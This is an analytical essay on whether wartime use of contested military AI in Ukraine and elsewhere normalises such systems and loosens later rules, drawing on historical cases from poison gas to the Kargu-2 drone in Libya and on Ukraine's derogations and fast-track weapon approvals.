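# War as a testing ground for contested AI, and what it does to later rules

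## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Armies fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran in recent years have used artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, suggest targets and steer drones, and private companies have supplied much of the software. Among the best known is Palantir, an American data-analytics firm. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told TIME magazine that there are "things that we can do on the battlefield" which the company "could not do in a domestic context". *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024), which reported his remark, also quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, calling the country "the best test ground for all the newest tech".

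Karp gave no examples, and the remark can mean several things. It may mean only that some military software, such as software that finds enemy artillery, has no use in the United States. But Karp may also have meant that law or public opinion would stop the company at home, and critics have taken it that way. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ukraine’s battle-tested tech* (2024), from a Canadian peace research group, treats the remark as an admission. That reading raises two questions. Does war let armies and companies field AI systems that peacetime rules would block, until the systems seem ordinary and their makers respectable? And do the people who write the next rules then adjust them to fit those systems?

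The question concerns contested AI systems. A system is contested if, before or during its use in war, regulators, courts, states or rights groups disputed whether it was lawful or acceptable. Software that schedules lorry repairs, for example, falls outside the question.

### Five links

The claim is a chain of five links: permission, use, normalisation, reputational rehabilitation and a changed rule. A long chain is weak even when every link is fairly strong, which is easy to overlook when reasoning from permission to a changed rule. If each link followed from those before it four times in five, all five would hold about one time in three.

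Permission means that war removed an obstacle to using a tool. Showing this requires evidence of both the obstacle, such as a regulator's order, court ruling or statute, and the decree, exemption or quiet waiver that allowed the tool to be used despite it. A state can also derogate, which means giving formal notice that it is suspending some human rights obligations during an emergency. The usual evidence against this link is that no rule barred the tool at home, and the claim that it "could not" be used there meant only that there had been no occasion to use it.

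It is often hard to establish that an AI system has been used in a war. Karp says that Palantir's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", which outsiders cannot check. The Ploughshares Monitor points out that companies want to report success, and that Ukrainian commanders have troops to encourage and allies to persuade. In November 2023 Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told a defence conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much" in Ukraine. Strike logs, unit records and operators' testimony would count as evidence of use, but a demonstration for visitors or a trial that the army dropped after a month would not.

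Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat a once exceptional practice as ordinary, needing no special justification. Much of the evidence for it is that commanders stop asking for special authority, ministries stop explaining why they buy the tool, and other armies adopt it without debate. A practice remains exceptional, however often soldiers repeat it, if each use still needs a superior's approval or if the authority for it lapses at the ceasefire.

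Reputational rehabilitation requires a bad name beforehand, a better one afterwards, and some reason to credit the war with the difference. Sellers certainly think war helps. An investor in Ukrainian start-ups told Bergengruen that at one European defence conference nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. A company can make such "combat-proven" claims whether or not anyone measured how the product performed. Bergengruen judged that Palantir's campaign to repair its reputation was working, and cited the Israeli defence ministry's deal with the company in January 2024. The deal is decent evidence about defence ministries but poor evidence about the company's critics. Amnesty International objected that government agencies used Palantir's tools to track and arrest migrants, and a contract with an army does not address that objection. Better evidence would be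 a buyer or regulator who had refused the company before the war and gave its war record as the reason for a change of mind.

A changed rule can be a treaty, statute, court ruling or official policy that is looser than its predecessor or an earlier draft, provided some record connects the loosening to the war, such as a minister citing battlefield results in the debate. Rules that were never written are harder to assess because they leave no drafting record. Evidence against the link includes rules that became stricter, stayed the same or were already loose before the war.

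### Rival outcomes

War may instead expose a tool's failures, because it involves much more jamming, hacking and deception than peacetime testing. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, studied failures involving automated air defences, including the shooting-down of three airliners (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, concludes that the difficulty of supervising complex automated systems contributed to such disasters. Yet armies kept using the systems, and a 2017 count found 89 states operating some type of air defence. Exposing a tool's failures therefore breaks the chain only if somebody then withdraws or restricts the tool.

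Use in war may also lead to a ban. States first restricted mines and then, after years of civilian casualties, most of them prohibited the anti-personnel kind. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and the political scientist Hendrik Huelss (2022) sort weapons by when regulation came. Submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons had all been used in war before states regulated them, whereas states banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational. Mines are a difficult case for the chain in which permission leads to use, use to normalisation, and normalisation to a permissive rule. Armies had been permitted to use mines for decades and considered them ordinary, yet most states still banned the anti-personnel kind.

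The rival explanation that is probably hardest to rule out is that the tool would have spread without the war. Palantir had sold its software to US immigration enforcement, the FBI, the Pentagon and foreign intelligence agencies before it offered Ukraine anything. The Ploughshares Monitor cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police's use of the company's tools and heard from officers about a gap between what was promised and what the tools did in practice. Palantir still expanded into health care, without a battlefield record.

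Separating the effect of war from ordinary commercial spread requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the same tool over the same years without the war. A single case almost never supplies one, because it shows only what happened with the war, while other things were changing too. AI improved quickly after 2022 for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. Companies that volunteer for a war also differ from those that stay away, often because they already wanted government customers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) face a similar problem in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which treats smaller wars as testing grounds for military AI and names "norm erosion" as one of five factors that recur on the routes from such wars to catastrophe. They warn that a common cause, above all the general spread of AI capability, may lead an analyst to count the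 same effect more than once, and that their judgements concern the direction of a change and not its size.

Partial substitutes include comparing a company that took part in a war with a competitor that did not, comparing a country at war with a neighbour at peace, and looking for officials who cited the war as the reason for their decisions. The comparison between countries is imperfect because a war can also influence countries at peace. Taiwan, for example, was not at war but cited Ukraine as its model when it brought commercial drone makers into its military programme.

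### What a norm is, and how one changes

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. "Proper" here means what people in a given setting accept, which can be appalling. Slavery was once a norm in this sense, an example Bode gives in an interview in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026).

Norms change in two ways. States can negotiate in public and record the result in a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration, a process that is easy to follow because there is a date, a text and a list of signatories. Norms can also change through practice, which is what Bode and Huelss study. In an early article, they cite the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined agreed ideas about how to fight (Bode and Huelss 2017).

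In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works in an organisation such as an army. In their account, officers and engineers settle on a way of doing things because it is fast or keeps their own soldiers alive, and repetition makes it standard procedure. The procedure then determines what the fundamental norm means in practice, and people come to regard what was merely efficient as legitimate. Their main example is American drone strikes. The legal arguments about them were never settled, but in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of strikes on people and targets that the government deemed a threat.

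Air defence is a clearer example. In the 1960s navies faced low-flying anti-ship missiles that human crews were too slow to stop, so designers automated detection, tracking and much of the targeting. The operator became a supervisor with a veto and, according to Bode, sometimes had as little as ten seconds to use it. Governments have since agreed in several declarations that people must keep adequate control over force. Human control here means the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can stop a particular use of force. The declarations do not specify how much control is enough, and Bode argues that decades of practice had already set a low standard before diplomats took up the matter.

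None of this turns practice into law. Customary international law, which is unwritten, needs a general practice of states and a belief that the law requires or allows that practice. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that drone strikes by a few states fall well short of this standard. They claim only that such practice creates a status quo that later objectors find harder to challenge.

The claim is plausible but hard to test. Militaries keep most of the relevant practice secret, so Bode's team has to piece it together from manufacturers' brochures, accident reports and conversations with diplomats. The history of air defence supports the idea that practice creates norms, but it does not show that battle does, because much of that history took place in design offices during the Cold War.

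### The law that applies in war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, imposes three main duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to target only fighters and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check the target, choose the weapon and timing so as to spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the facts change.

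These duties apply to any technology, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapon systems, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, discusses them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Because the user does not know exactly what such a weapon will strike, or when, the ICRC holds that a commander must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That may be feasible for a warship or a radar, which is military by nature, but a lorry or a school is a lawful target only while an armed force is using it for military ends, and a person's status can change in seconds. Under the ICRC's definition, software that only locks on to a target a person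 has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. The paper does not cover decision-support systems, which gather and rank information for a person who decides.

The ICRC also gives a baseline for measuring change. Most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or ships, in places without civilians, with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening and warns that new patterns of use "may become difficult to reverse" if states do not agree on a treaty.

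Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. On paper, this weapons review is the main check on a weapon before it reaches the battlefield, and it applies in peace as well as war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) shows that the check is weak in practice. More than 170 states are bound by the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, and reviewers mostly work in secret. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although they never joined the protocol, the United States as a matter of policy.

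Buchan says a good test record may reflect luck if nobody can explain why an AI system tells soldiers from civilians correctly. It is also debatable whether the duty to review covers software that only recommends targets. Buchan thinks it does, because such software directly affects an army's ability to attack, but the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, whereas Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Under Buchan's rule, whether software that engineers rewrite at the front gets a new review would depend on who decides which changes are material.

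### Why privacy law mostly stops at the barracks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a civil law, gives people the right to learn what an organisation holds about them and, in many cases, to have it erased. Independent authorities can fine organisations that break it. The regulation does not cover national security, because EU member states kept responsibility for it. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has its own exemptions for national security and defence, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems built or used solely for military purposes.

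Part of the reason is constitutional, because parliaments and treaty-writers gave privacy regulators power over companies and civil agencies and left armies to defence ministries and military courts. Part is practical, because an army can hardly notify enemy soldiers that it holds their photographs, or delete the pictures on request. Lawmakers have also assumed that the law of war should govern what armies do, although its three duties concern attacks and cover little about where a database came from.

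As a result, different officials examine the same product for different faults. Clearview AI, for example, can supply an army abroad while a finding by Canada's privacy commissioner that its face database broke Canadian privacy law still stands. The exemption covers only military use, so the civil rules apply again when a police force or a welfare office buys the same software. In the Ruigrok interview, however, Bode warns of a "slippery slope", on which people who accept weak human control over weapons come to accept it in policing, welfare and employment as well. She is also interested in whether influence runs the other way in China, where developers who build AI to meet strict civil rules may carry some of those limits into military versions.

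## What earlier wars did to rules on new weapons and surveillance, 1914 to 2021

Older wars are a better test than recent ones of whether permitting a contested technology in war leads to looser rules, because their rules have had time to settle. Poison gas, unrestricted submarine warfare, blinding lasers, killing by drone and the fingerprinting of occupied populations all drew objections before or soon after armies adopted them. If permission has that effect, wartime use should have weakened the objections, and looser rules should have followed. Parts of this happened in several cases, but wartime use of gas left the rule against it stronger than before.

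### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that the delegates agreed largely because they thought the promise would matter little. The promise bound signatories only in wars against each other, and it lapsed once a non-signatory joined the fighting.

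On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Because the gas came from cylinders, not shells, Germany could say it had kept to the letter of the 1899 Hague declaration on gas projectiles. It also argued that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too, and by the usual estimate gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war.

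In 1918, gas seemed well on its way to becoming an ordinary weapon. Both sides had used it, several armies had created chemical warfare departments, and there was a plausible argument in its defence. This changed partly by accident. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the chemical warfare departments wanted to avoid being closed after the war, so both campaigned with wildly exaggerated accounts of what new gases could do. Opponents of gas were spreading the same frightening stories, so hardly anyone contradicted them. The public concluded that governments should ban gas, although the lobbyists had wanted governments to prepare for it.

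At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a ban on any first use anyway. The other delegates went along because the ban seemed to repeat what the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles already said, and because it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using gas in war but not possessing it. Many states joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind.

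Price and Tannenwald reject the simplest explanation for the renewed ban, that gas was not much use because the wind could turn and troops could wear masks, since armies often judged it to be useful. In the Pacific during the Second World War, American forces could have used gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels without fear of retaliation in kind, but did not. Even where fear of retaliation did exist, it is an incomplete explanation. Governments had just as much reason to fear firebombing or submarine attacks on their merchant ships, yet they used both against their enemies.

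Their explanation is that legal and public hostility kept armies from making gas a standard part of their equipment and training, so they were not ready to use it in 1939. On this account, the norm had much of its effect in the 1920s and 1930s, by keeping gas from becoming a normal weapon. Some of that unreadiness may instead have come from generals who disliked an awkward weapon, and it is hard to say how much.

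Italy broke the Geneva Protocol in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq broke it in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Neither government claimed, as Germany had in 1915, that gas was humane. Senator David Reed had also made that claim when the US Senate debated the Protocol, saying that gas would only blind "the next savage race" for an hour or so. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule. Price and Tannenwald also find a double standard in the taboo. Italy said that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, and Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended its use of gas by telling critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

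Price said on the American history programme BackStory, in *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, that those who used gas and would not admit it strengthened the idea that gas was aberrant. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) made the same case about Syria, where both sides denied responsibility for a large chemical attack and the government then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. But denial may show only that a government fears punishment. In 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the treaty, a joint investigation by the UN and the treaty's inspectors blamed its government for a sarin attack that year on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

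### Unrestricted submarine warfare

Under the old law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy merchant vessel only after stopping it and getting the people on board to safety. The rule suited submarines badly because they were fragile on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew. In the First World War Germany declared zones in which it sank ships without warning, and Britain adopted the practice in retaliation. Governments nevertheless restored the old rule for submarines in a treaty of 1930 and again in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany accepted. An earlier draft, from the Washington conference, would have let states try offending commanders as if for piracy. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, defence counsel at Nuremberg pointed out in July 1946 that the 1930 treaty had dropped criminal punishment.

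The Protocol broke down within weeks of war breaking out in 1939. On 17 October Karl Dönitz, the commander of Germany's submarines, ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. In December he ordered crews not to rescue survivors, and a British prosecutor read out that order in court on 14 January 1946, according to Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021).

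The Nuremberg Tribunal did not hold Dönitz guilty over British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, put many in escorted convoys, and ordered them to report submarines by radio and ram them if possible. But it found that sinking neutral ships without warning in a war zone broke the Protocol, because states had known about the zones of 1914–18 when they signed it and had made no exception for them. Dönitz's lawyers also argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous for submarines. The Tribunal replied that a commander who could not rescue a crew was not allowed to sink the ship and had to let it pass.

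The judges then declined to base any part of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches. They cited a British Admiralty order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the written answers of the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who said the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years on other grounds. Three US naval officers who attended the trial objected to it, writing in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* that prosecuting military men was a "distinct anomaly".

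The judges upheld the Protocol but refused to punish its breach. The rule did loosen for merchant ships that help their side fight. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that lawyers and naval officers completed in 1994, lists sailing in an enemy convoy and assisting enemy intelligence among the acts that make a merchant ship lose its protection. Neutral ships are still protected. Wartime practice changed the part of the rule that both navies had found unworkable, and an international court recorded the reasons, which makes this one of the clearest historical cases of the fifth link.

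### Blinding lasers

In the 1980s, several armies that already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs began developing lasers to blind people. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC then held a series of expert meetings at which doctors explained what sudden, incurable blindness does to a person, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American weapon programmes. The United States had resisted a ban but dropped its opposition that September. In October 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing a blinding laser, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibits lasers designed to blind the naked eye permanently, and their transfer.

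The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies. It does not cover rangefinders or bomb-guidance lasers, or any blindness they cause incidentally. No general could point to a battle won with a blinding laser, and no soldiers had come to depend on one, so the case does not show that a ban can survive a weapon's success in war.

### Killing by drone

Since 1976, American presidents have forbidden government employees to carry out assassinations. In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings of Palestinians as extrajudicial. On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, a suspect in the bombing of the warship USS Cole, and the other people in his car.

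American officials argued that the country was at war with al-Qaeda wherever its members were, and was acting in self-defence. Critics answered that Yemen was not a battlefield, so human rights law applied and permitted killing only to stop an imminent threat to life. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that targeted killings were neither always lawful nor always unlawful, and that soldiers should make an arrest where they could. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, wrote in a 2013 report that arbitrary killing is unlawful in war and peace alike. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC's online casebook, excerpts the report.

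More countries carried out drone strikes while the argument over them continued. Britain killed one of its own citizens, Reyaad Khan, with a drone in Syria in 2015, and Pakistan carried out its first armed drone strike the next month. No treaty changed, but the objections had some effect. In 2013 Barack Obama's administration required "near certainty" that no civilian would die in strikes outside war zones, which is stricter than the law of war. But this was policy, not law, and the next administration relaxed it in 2017.

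### Biometric registration in Iraq and Afghanistan

Almost no rules restricted the American military's biometric registration of people in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US Privacy Act of 1974 protects only citizens and permanent residents, and no independent regulator oversaw what American troops collected in Iraq. After the assault on Falluja in November 2004, marines recorded the fingerprints, irises and faces of residents who wanted to return and gave them identity cards. In both wars soldiers compared fingerprints lifted from bombs with those on file, which could identify the bomb-maker. In Afghanistan they took handheld scanners to checkpoints and villages, and they also registered Afghans who worked for them. The records went to a Pentagon database in the United States.

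In June 2008 President George W. Bush directed federal agencies to use compatible methods and share biometric records of suspected terrorists. This gave the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which checks people at the border, better access to records soldiers had collected. But in 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 630,000 records from one Army device did not meet the agreed standard and could not be sent automatically to the FBI.

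The Intercept reported that the Taliban captured some of the American military's handheld biometric scanners when they took Kabul in August 2021. It was unclear how much data the Taliban could read from them, because the main database was in the United States. Reporters for MIT Technology Review thought the Afghan government's payroll system was more dangerous, because it held about half a million records on soldiers and police, including details of their relatives. In 2022 German security researchers bought an American military scanner on eBay and found the data of 2,632 people on it. No new treaty or American statute on wartime biometrics followed.

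### The boomerang argument

In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that methods of control governments try abroad tend to come home. They call this the boomerang effect, an image the Martinican writer Aimé Césaire had used for colonialism. Courts and voters restrain a government much less abroad than at home, so its officials can experiment on foreigners. In their account, the methods return by four routes. Intervening abroad concentrates decisions in the central government. The people involved learn skills and come to see harsh methods as normal. They later take jobs in police forces, agencies and private companies, and reorganise the work there. Equipment built for the intervention also makes it cheaper to watch or control people at home.

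Coyne and Hall expect only some methods used abroad to return home. King Leopold ruled the Congo by mutilation and murder, and Belgians would have seen and rejected such methods in Belgium. Surveillance is easier to bring home because people notice it less.

Their main example is Ralph Van Deman, an American officer who built up files on the finances, families and politics of leading Filipinos during the US occupation. In May 1917 the army put him in charge of a new military intelligence section. The section worked with a volunteer league that carried out more than three million investigations in little over a year. Another example is John Nelson, who had served in an elite marine unit in Vietnam and proposed the small, heavily armed squads that became the Los Angeles police's first SWAT team in 1967.

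Both examples are weaker than they look. The army showed little interest in Van Deman's ideas when he came home in 1902, and adopted them only after the United States entered a much larger war. Officials later undid some of the work: the government stopped using the volunteers as spies, and in 1929 the secretary of state closed a secret code-breaking bureau. SWAT deployments rose from about 3,000 a year in 1980 to 45,000 in the early 2000s, mostly in years without a large American occupation abroad. The war on drugs probably explains more of that growth than Vietnam does. Coyne and Hall allow that methods can take decades to return home and that the return can be reversed, which is fair to the history but makes their theory hard to disprove.

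Higate (2025), in a review of Julian Go's *Policing Empires*, admires Go's history of colonial methods in British and American policing but says that Go uses "militarization" as a catch-all. The word implies that the police were once unmilitary, when they may have been warlike from the start. Miller points out in another review, *Julian Go, Policing Empires*, that Go himself challenges the usual story that the London and New York police began as civil forces. Morefield, in *Beyond boomerang*, argues that violence at home and violence abroad influence each other in more complex ways than the boomerang metaphor suggests.

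Biometrics fit the argument better, because specific records can be traced from one agency to another. But the United States began fingerprinting foreign visitors at its airports in January 2004, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and before the large military databases existed. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added records and suspects to a border system that would have existed without them. Kempkey and colleagues face a similar timing problem with Mexican drug cartels. Cartel-linked men reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but cartel drone attacks had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022.

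### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the country's arms embargo, described what looked like the first attack by autonomous weapons on people. The reported attack took place in the spring of 2020, when Turkey was helping the UN-recognised government drive the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, away from Tripoli. According to the panel (2021), armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops, and the autonomous systems had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision.

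The passage supports much less than the headlines' claim that killer robots had arrived. It describes how the drones were programmed, but it does not establish that any of them attacked while out of contact with an operator, and it gives no date, place or victim for such an attack. The sources for that part of the report included confidential military contacts and social media commentary. The panel also dates its identification of the Kargu-2's transfer to 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, although the drones could have arrived unnoticed before then. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the war and the pandemic had kept the investigators mostly at a distance, and that it is hard to see how anyone could know the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio signals.

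Rešlová's case study reprints an article from The Verge in which two specialists disagree. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought they could have done so, "but we don't necessarily know". McDonald pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualties to one weapon. The Verge quoted the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the report those words refer to the forces' air defence systems.

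The manufacturer's chief executive denied that the drone attacks on its own and said an operator had to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. The denial is some evidence, but the company had advertised machine learning that could engage a "vehicle, person etc."

Which weapon counts as the first autonomous one depends on the definition. Israel's Harpy, which circles an area and dives on radar emissions, dates from the 1980s, and by a loose definition even a landmine is an autonomous weapon. The international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), thought the debate about a first robot killing missed the point, which was whether the drone could recognise soldiers who were unconscious, wounded or trying to surrender. Commanders who knew it could not and used it anyway might in effect be ordering that no one be spared, which is a war crime.

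The arms embargo was the only rule the Kargu-2 clearly broke, and the panel held Turkey responsible. The immediate reaction was a call for stricter rules on autonomy. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argued that governments should settle the definitions immediately, and in August 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

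### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Military usefulness | Used by both sides | Visible horror | Organised campaign | Existing rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Disputed | Yes | High | Yes, helped by the industry's scare stories | Yes, 1899 | Ban renewed in 1925 |
| Submarines | High | Yes | Lower, far out at sea | Weak | Yes, 1936 | Rule kept, breach not punished |
| Blinding lasers | Untested | No use | Foreseen by doctors | Yes | No specific rule | Ban in 1995 |
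| Drone killing | High for the user | Mostly one side | Often hidden | Yes, but divided over which law applied | General law only | Practice spread, law still disputed |
| Biometrics | Moderate | Mostly one side | Low | Very little | Almost none | Practice spread, no new rule |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions properly, and some of the entries are matters of judgement. The most useful comparison is between gas and submarines, because both sides used both and a rule already existed for each. Use by both sides evidently does not determine whether a rule becomes stronger or weaker. In the 1920s, shared use meant that every major army knew what it was like to be gassed, whereas in 1946 it spared Dönitz a heavier sentence.

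Usefulness is the more likely explanation. According to the Nuremberg Tribunal, submarines did almost all the real damage that the German navy inflicted, and obeying the Protocol would have taken away their main advantage. Nasu argues more generally that a weapons treaty works only when a weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefit. That fits submarines and lasers, but it fits gas less well if Price and Tannenwald are right that armies valued it. Nor does it fit landmines, which most states banned although armies found them useful. The recent withdrawals from the ban by Finland, Poland and the Baltic states show that some still find them useful.

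An existing rule seems to help even after states have broken it. Hughes could present the gas ban as a reaffirmation, which was much easier than proposing a new rule. General law helps campaigners less, because each government can say it already complies, as the United States did with drones.

Horror matters, but it does not explain much by itself. Price argues that the public got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians killed by gas. If so, horror protects a rule only while use of the weapon stays rare. It is poorly suited to protecting rules on military AI. Anyone could see what gas had done to a soldier, but as Kallenborn said of the Libyan drones, a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one with a pilot.

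## How Ukraine became a test site, 2022 to 2025

In the world wars, governments mostly broke or evaded the rules on new weapons first and argued about them afterwards. Ukraine changed its own rules openly, through decrees, cabinet resolutions and diplomatic notices. Readers can therefore check whether each of the old rules had blocked contested AI, and several had not.

### The derogation notices

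Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and President Volodymyr Zelensky imposed martial law the same day. On 28 February Ukraine gave notice that it was derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In the notice, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Note Verbale* (2022), Ukraine went through its constitution article by article and named the treaty rights that each wartime restriction might affect. The list included the home, correspondence, movement, speech, elections, assembly, property, work, strikes and education.

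Article 32 of the constitution is the listed article that matters most for AI. It forbids collecting, storing, using or spreading confidential information about people without their consent. Ukraine said that restricting it meant derogating from the right to private life under both treaties. But Article 32 already let parliament make exceptions for national security, and the European Convention also allows them, so Ukraine might have been able to justify much of its wartime data-gathering without derogating. Lilian Apostol, the consultant who wrote the Council of Europe's *Legal analysis of the derogation made by Ukraine* (2022) to help Ukrainian judges, noted that most scholars think the treaties' ordinary exceptions are enough for emergencies. Apostol found the derogation valid but said it suspended no rights, so judges still had to ask whether each measure was lawful, necessary, proportionate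 and free of discrimination.

Ukraine first gave notice of a derogation in June 2015, because of the fighting in the east, and that notice already covered the right to private life.

In April 2024 Ukraine withdrew its derogations on forced labour, freedom of religion, effective remedy, discrimination and the political activity of foreigners, but kept those on private life, expression, assembly, property, education, elections and movement, according to the Council of Europe's *Note of Information* (2024). It restored the right to an effective remedy only in part, because it had given separate notice about its wartime rules on detention and criminal investigation. In January 2025 it told the UN that those rules still required a derogation from that right, although its Constitutional Court had struck down one of them in July 2024. The January 2025 notice is in the Dutch government's treaty database,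 under *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, along with the updates Ukraine sends as it extends martial law, 90 days at a time. The latest extension listed there began in February 2026.

The derogation shrank while the army's use of AI grew, which does not fit the idea that wartime exceptions only accumulate. But the right that matters most for surveillance was among those Ukraine did not restore. The notices also do not approve any particular tool. They are most relevant to software that handles personal data, such as Clearview AI's face search, and have little to do with whether a drone may steer itself.

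### Approval on the maker's own tests

In peacetime, a new Ukrainian weapon goes through a procedure called adoption into service. The state commissions a design, a developer builds it, and state trials show whether it meets the specification. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives the example of a rifle barrel that must survive 10,000 shots (*Adoption into service, authorization for operational use, and codification of new weapons*). Testers fire it at different rates and in heat, cold and dirt. If it fails, the developer improves it and the testers try again, which can take years.

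In wartime, the ministry can instead authorise a weapon for use based on the developer's own test results. This shortcut rests on a cabinet resolution from February 2015, but it still had six stages and could take several months. On 21 November 2023 the cabinet dropped one of the slowest stages, an admission order that took about a month to pass through the ministry and the general staff. The ministry expected the whole procedure to take 20 days from then on, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry speeds up supply of new weapons to Armed Forces*. The cabinet also moved testing to the front, and a weapon that did well there would need no further tests. The ministry cited the Bohdana, a wheeled howitzer that had performed well in combat. State buyers no longer needed any approval to purchase small civilian drones, which soldiers convert for combat.

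In May 2024 the defence minister cut the approval time to ten days. The Ministry of Defence's *Only five documents* lists what a manufacturer must send: a letter describing the product, a test programme, a test report covering each claimed characteristic, draft technical specifications and the design documents. None is a legal assessment for the Article 36 weapons review, which Ukraine is obliged to carry out. Government lawyers may do the review separately, but ten days leaves little time for it.

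The rules for buying drones loosened in a similar way. In March 2023 the government began an experiment, due to end in March 2025, that let the armed forces buy drones and electronic warfare equipment by a simpler procedure. In December 2024 the cabinet replaced it with a standing procedure. Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, presented this as permanent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv to simplify procurement of drones, electronic warfare equipment*, but Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law* reported that the authority lasts only until martial law ends. The difference matters for whether wartime rules become normal, though so far the government has only extended the authority. By the spring of 2026 manufacturers were approving their own technical specifications, and a maker's own quality certificate was enough for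 the army to buy a tactical drone, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

These changes removed obstacles, as the permission link requires, but those obstacles had applied to every new weapon. As the ministry describes the procedure, a drone with AI on board follows the same path as a rifle. One such drone was the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian design that can detect camouflaged targets people often miss. According to *New Model Army* (Wagstaff, 2023), Kyiv approved its deployment in September 2023. No regulator had forbidden such drones in peacetime. The war created an urgent need for them and greatly reduced testing.

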